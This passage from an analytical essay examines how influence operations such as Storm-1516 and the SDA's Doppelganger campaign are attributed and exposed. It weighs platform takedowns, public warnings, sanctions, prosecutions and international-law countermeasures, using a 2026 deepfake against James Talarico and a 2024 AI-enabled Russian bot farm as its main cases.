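There is some evidence from hacking that exposure can deter attackers. Edwards and colleagues suggest that Chinese economic espionage against American companies may have declined because China was vulnerable to blame. The decline followed US indictments, which they say may have had little effect on the accused or their government. The indictment of the Internet Research Agency, by contrast, did not stop Prigozhin from later boasting that he had founded it.

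These cases can't show how often deterrence succeeds. Other companies may have seen what happened to SDA and turned down similar contracts, but there would be no record of the operations they never ran. Colley finds that disruptive measures can reduce the short-term spread of content and burden its producers, but that there is hardly any research on how they affect an adversary's decisions. He still supports these measures, arguing that anything that makes operations more expensive or less effective makes them less worthwhile.

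### Does exposure advertise an operation?

Some researchers worry that exposure can help an operator. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents, concluded that people had overestimated Doppelganger's impact, and that countermeasures had not worked as intended because SDA exploited them to strengthen its position.

A contractor can show its client press coverage as proof that its work matters. In the SDA files that Laine and colleagues describe, a report on the pigs' heads ends with a long list of news articles. Other reports mention fact-checks that debunked the operation's stories. Russian officials may also like the attention, since more influence campaigns strengthen "the image of a global Russian power", according to one leaked message.

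Publicity can cancel out much of a penalty. In the earlier example with q = 0.4, f = 0.1 and P = 5, the threat of punishment was worth 1.5 and deterred an actor who stood to gain 1. If each punishment also brings publicity worth 3 to the actor, the net penalty falls to 2. The threat is then worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the actor goes ahead.

The case against exposure is weaker than SDA's press clippings suggest, because coverage of a crime is different from a report that exposes who ordered it. Journalists would have covered severed pigs' heads outside mosques whether or not anyone had named the sponsor. The same is true of another operation in the files, in which vandals filled the exhaust pipes of hundreds of German cars with foam. One participant told Zakharova, "Deutsche Welle is writing about us," but the German broadcaster's story was about the vandalism.

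Exposure is useful even if it deters nobody. It helps platforms find related accounts and warns people the operators are trying to recruit. And if investigators say nothing, a contractor can report whatever results it likes to its client. SDA's internal reports claimed over 86 million views for a false story that President Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in Dubai, and the client may have had no independent way to check that figure.

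Investigators can make exposure less flattering by publishing an operation's real reach along with its name. OpenAI did this in the Takaichi case, where hardly anyone had seen the posts. A contractor would struggle to use such a report to justify a larger budget.

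## How much certainty accountability needs

Deterrence is only one reason to respond to an influence operation. A platform may want to stop a lie from spreading, an official may want to warn voters, and a prosecutor may want to hold someone responsible for a crime. Each response depends on a different claim about the operation and has its own standard of proof.

| Response | What someone must establish | Standard of proof | Who decides | How a target can contest it |
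|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts | The accounts are deceptive; no operator or sponsor needed | The platform's own rules | The platform | Appeal to the platform; in the EU, also go to an independent dispute body or a court |
| Warning the public | The content is false or the accounts are fake; a cluster, if the warning names one | None in law; careful publishers state their confidence | Journalists, researchers, agencies | Reply, ask for a correction, sue for defamation |
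| Naming a state | The sponsor | None in law; usually an intelligence agency's judgement | Ministers or senior officials | Deny it and demand evidence |
| US sanctions | A person's or organisation's link to conduct that an executive order covers | Reason to believe | The Treasury | Petition for removal; ask a court for review, which is usually deferential |
| EU sanctions | The person's or organisation's own role, or their link to someone responsible | A sufficiently solid factual basis | EU governments, unanimously | Write to the Council; ask the EU's General Court to annul the listing |
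| US prosecution | A particular defendant's acts and intent | Probable cause to charge; beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Prosecutors and a grand jury, then a trial jury | Defend the case at trial |
| Countermeasures | A state's legal responsibility for a breach | Unsettled | The injured state | Protest, negotiate, or go to an international court that has jurisdiction |

A more serious accusation doesn't always require stronger evidence. A minister can accuse a foreign government of attacking an election without having to convince a judge, but EU governments that freeze a translator's bank account may have to defend their evidence in court.

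### Removing accounts without naming anyone

A false identity can be reason enough to remove an account. On 20 October 2026 an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted videos in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of sexually assaulting him at school in 2012. Lewis is a real former student of Talarico's. Lead Stories reached him by phone the next day (*Fact Check*, 2026), and he said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him.

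Lewis's denial is better evidence for removal than the detection tool's ratings, which put the two videos at 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. A genuine witness might alter a video with AI, but the owner of this account was plainly posing as someone else. X suspended the account without needing to know whether the owner was in Moscow or Texas.

X called the roughly 200,000 accounts it announced on 27 August 2026 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". It said that the approximately 200 that discussed AI and energy had posted "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). That headline presented a suspected Chinese origin as an act by China, and so did the headline of Nitzberg (2026), *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*.

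DiResta points out that a platform's technical data may not show whether a government directs such a network. Zhang (2026) notes in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that X also did not say how the other accounts were used. In 2019, by contrast, Twitter said it had "reliable evidence" that 936 core accounts were state-backed, and it separated them from a spam network of about 200,000.

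On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks aimed at that year's midterm elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta's team at Stanford and the Atlantic Council's DFRLab published their analysis on 1 November, a week before the vote. It covered both the networks' reach and the limits of Twitter's attribution. Of 705,864 tweets, 84% had received no likes.

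### Two weeks before election day

Early voting in Texas began the day before the Talarico video appeared, so a correction that took a week would have come too late for some voters. The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, according to Jessica Brandt in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Almost 24 hours after the post, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were still repeating the accusation, apparently because they found no authoritative rebuttal.

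Researchers named a suspect within a day. On 21 October, Graphika attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the "Olesya" video (Shalev, 2026, *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*). The security company Alethea and researchers at Clemson University reached the same conclusion.

The evidence varied in strength. In 2024 Storm-1516 had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president and, like Talarico, a former teacher. *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) quotes Clemson's Darren Linvill as saying "the story is recycled". But the Walz story was famous, so anyone could have copied it.

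The accounts that spread the video are a better clue. Linvill found that they had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). An impostor could not easily fake that history, although about 15 of the first accounts to share the post were marketing bots, which may work for any customer. This is good evidence that the video belongs to the Storm-1516 cluster. The further claim that Russian military intelligence was behind it depends on earlier investigations of Storm-1516, to which the video adds nothing.

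Official confirmation came indirectly, through two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes said they had received a classified report on a Russian campaign to discredit candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Warner named Talarico as a target. The report may contain intelligence that no outside researcher has, but the public could not read it and had to rely on the accounts of two members of Talarico's party.

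The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not answer a reporter's request for comment. On the night before the election, Shalev could find no statement from CISA, the FBI or the director of national intelligence that named Russia (*Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, 2026).

Those three bodies had acted much faster in October 2024. They publicly blamed Russian actors for a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, the day after it appeared. More formal responses rarely come before a vote. The US Treasury sanctioned a Russian think tank over the Walz fake eight weeks after the 2024 election. Germany's government publicly accused Russia in December 2025 of using Storm-1516 against the German election that February.

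The most certain claim in the Talarico case, that the man in the video was not Zyon Lewis, was also the most useful to someone about to vote.

### The 2024 bot farm

In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. The operators had used AI to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* names two of the personas, Sue Williamson and Ricardo Abbott. The Kyiv Independent's *US Justice Department announces moves targeting Russia-linked social media bot farm* reported that the FBI's director called this the first disruption of a Russian-sponsored bot farm that used generative AI, and that American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a joint advisory on the bot farm's methods.

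The operators used the domains to create email addresses, with which they registered accounts on X. In an affidavit, the FBI said that an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised the software's development. It also said that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led a private organisation that used the bot farm, with the Kremlin's approval and money.

This attribution was essential to the legal case. Buying a domain name is normally legal, and so is praising Vladimir Putin. But US sanctions prohibit companies from supplying the FSB, so prosecutors argued that the FSB's use of American domains broke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and that the payments for them broke money-laundering law. Prosecutors could not have made that argument if investigators had known only that somebody in Russia ran the accounts. X didn't need the attribution, because it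 suspended the accounts voluntarily, according to GZERO Media's *Old MacDonald had a Russian bot farm*.

The government had court approval for the seizures and searches, according to The Express Tribune's *US disrupted pro-Kremlin, AI-enhanced social media operation*, but that approval was not a finding that its whole account was true. A judge issuing a warrant hears only the government's side and decides only whether there is probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime. The department announced no charges against individuals with the seizures, so no jury tested the claim about the Kremlin.

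To convict someone, prosecutors must prove that person's own acts and intent. They usually bring charges over concealment or money, since the First Amendment protects most political speech. In September 2024, for example, they charged two RT employees with conspiring to launder money and to act as unregistered foreign agents. Nearly $10 million had allegedly gone to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. The Regulatory Review calls this approach reactive because each case leaves the wider infrastructure in place. Bringing a case does, however, require prosecutors to say exactly what the accused did.

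### EU sanctions and the judges who review them

The EU can freeze a person's assets and ban them from travelling to its member states without a criminal trial. In October 2024 it created a sanctions regime for Russian hybrid activities, which include information manipulation. A member state or the EU's foreign policy chief proposes a name, and all member governments must agree. In December 2025 they listed John Mark Dougan for his part in Storm-1516.

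A listed person can ask the General Court to annul the decision. In *Kadi* (2013), a case about terrorism sanctions, the EU's highest court held that at least one of the stated reasons must be specific, supported by evidence and sufficient on its own to justify the listing. The EU authorities must show that their reasons are well founded, and the listed person does not have to prove innocence. Judges can ask to see confidential evidence.

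Some legal challenges to sanctions succeed. In March 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of Yevgeny Prigozhin. EU governments had described her as the owner of Concord, the company accused of funding the Internet Research Agency, but they could not show that she still owned it. The family relationship alone was not enough to justify the listing.

The Council often builds its files largely from press articles and other public material, so a mistake in a published attribution can become a reason to freeze someone's assets.

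The EU also sanctions people who act openly. In the same round as Dougan, it sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel, accusing him of acting as a mouthpiece for Russian propaganda in regular broadcast appearances. Nobody needs forensic evidence to establish who spoke in a broadcast, so the dispute in such a case is over whether the speech justifies the penalty, which better attribution cannot settle.

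### When propaganda breaks international law

Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. They must be proportionate, and the injured state must normally first call on the other state to stop. If the injured state blames the wrong state, its countermeasure is itself a breach of international law.

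Besides meeting the tests of state control, the operation has to break a legal rule. The most relevant rule prohibits intervention in another state's internal affairs. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice described prohibited intervention as the use of coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system. An election is clearly such a matter, but lawyers disagree about how propaganda could count as coercion.

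On the narrower view, persuasion is not coercion, even if the persuader lies. American and British legal officials have said that a state would break the rule by changing another country's election results through hacking. A fake video, by contrast, leaves voters free to ignore it. If lying to foreigners about politics were coercive, many governments would break the rule regularly, and some could use the rule as an excuse to suppress foreign journalism.

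On the broader view, covert deception can be coercive because it takes away people's ability to make an informed choice. Voters can discount an embassy's opinion of a candidate, but they can't do that when the embassy poses as the candidate's former pupil. Large-scale lies about the date of an election would be a stronger example, since people who believed them would lose their vote.

On the narrower view, the Talarico video would probably not justify countermeasures, even with perfect proof that Russian officials ordered it. According to Meduza, American intelligence agencies had found no proven Russian attempt to hack the election system. A government that doubts it can prove coercion can still expel diplomats or end cooperation, because those acts are legal either way.

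### Must a state publish its evidence?

No treaty imposes a general duty on states to publish their evidence before they accuse another state. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that international law contained no such duty, and Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same position in 2018. There is a strong practical argument for their position, because if a government publishes an intercepted message, the operators learn which channel to abandon, and a human source may go to prison.

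The opposing argument is that when evidence is secret, the public has to trust a government that may have its own reasons for making the accusation. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a non-binding norm that accusations against states should be substantiated. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr has proposed a binding rule requiring states to release enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim.

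Criminal defendants have a much stronger right to see the evidence, which can make a prosecution impossible. Concord hired American lawyers to contest the Internet Research Agency indictment and demanded to see the government's material. In March 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against the company, saying that a trial would risk exposing sensitive methods to a defendant that could not be meaningfully punished.

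AI is likely to make this conflict more common. Outsiders could see the language mistakes in Secondary Infektion's posts, but they can't see a company's prompt logs or an intelligence agency's intercepts. As the visible clues disappear, more of the evidence will be the kind that governments and companies prefer to withhold. They can reduce the problem by publishing the evidence that comes from open sources and stating which conclusions depend on secret material. In the Talarico case, readers who hadn't seen the classified report could still check that the accounts had shared older Storm-1516 videos.

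### Who can still investigate

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they curtailed free speech. The State Department's Global Engagement Center lost its legal authority at the end of 2024, and the administration closed its successor in April 2025.

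The classified report that Warner and Himes described shows that American agencies can still analyse Russian operations. They have more clearly lost capacity to inform the public about those operations, which was part of the closed units' work.

France has kept the two tasks together. VIGINUM, founded in 2021 under the prime minister's office, works mainly from publicly accessible data and publishes technical reports, including one in May 2025 that analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations. Ministers decide whether to accuse a foreign state. The EEAS does similar work for the EU, but neither body is responsible for warning American voters.

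The EU has begun to enforce researchers' right to platform data under its Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to The Regulatory Review, no American law creates an equivalent right. Without one, outsiders depend on what platforms choose to release.

### The dispute over censorship

Critics of the now-closed American units say that officials used the threat of foreign propaganda to get Americans' lawful posts removed. A company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that also regulates it. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that the FBI and other bodies had probably pressured platforms unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

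In 2026 Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, released documents that she said showed the Global Engagement Center was deeply involved in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The alleged proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, which DiResta helped run. DiResta replies that the full documents show 15 relevant tips from the center, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. Her team thought nine were worth passing to a platform. The center didn't ask for anything to be removed in any of the tips, and platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them.

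Those figures are good evidence against the charge made about the center, though DiResta is defending her own project. They do not address the complaints about the FBI or the White House, which dealt with platforms directly.

Defenders of the units stress the timing. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak. Brandt, who once directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center, has a personal interest in this argument, but the silence about the Talarico video supports it.

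The two sides disagree less about exposure than about removal. Rogers herself welcomed X's takedown of the Chinese accounts as a move towards "counterspeech and exposure". A government could forbid officials from asking platforms to remove lawful posts and still pay analysts to publish what they find. The 2024 statement about the Bucks County video worked this way, telling voters who had made the video and leaving them to judge it.

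This would not stop a government from choosing accusations that suit it. President Trump has repeatedly rejected American intelligence assessments that Russia tried to help his 2016 campaign, but in the summer of 2026 he used a televised address to accuse China of interfering in the 2020 election. A new unit would be more credible if its analysts could publish findings without a politician's approval and if outside researchers had the data to challenge those findings.
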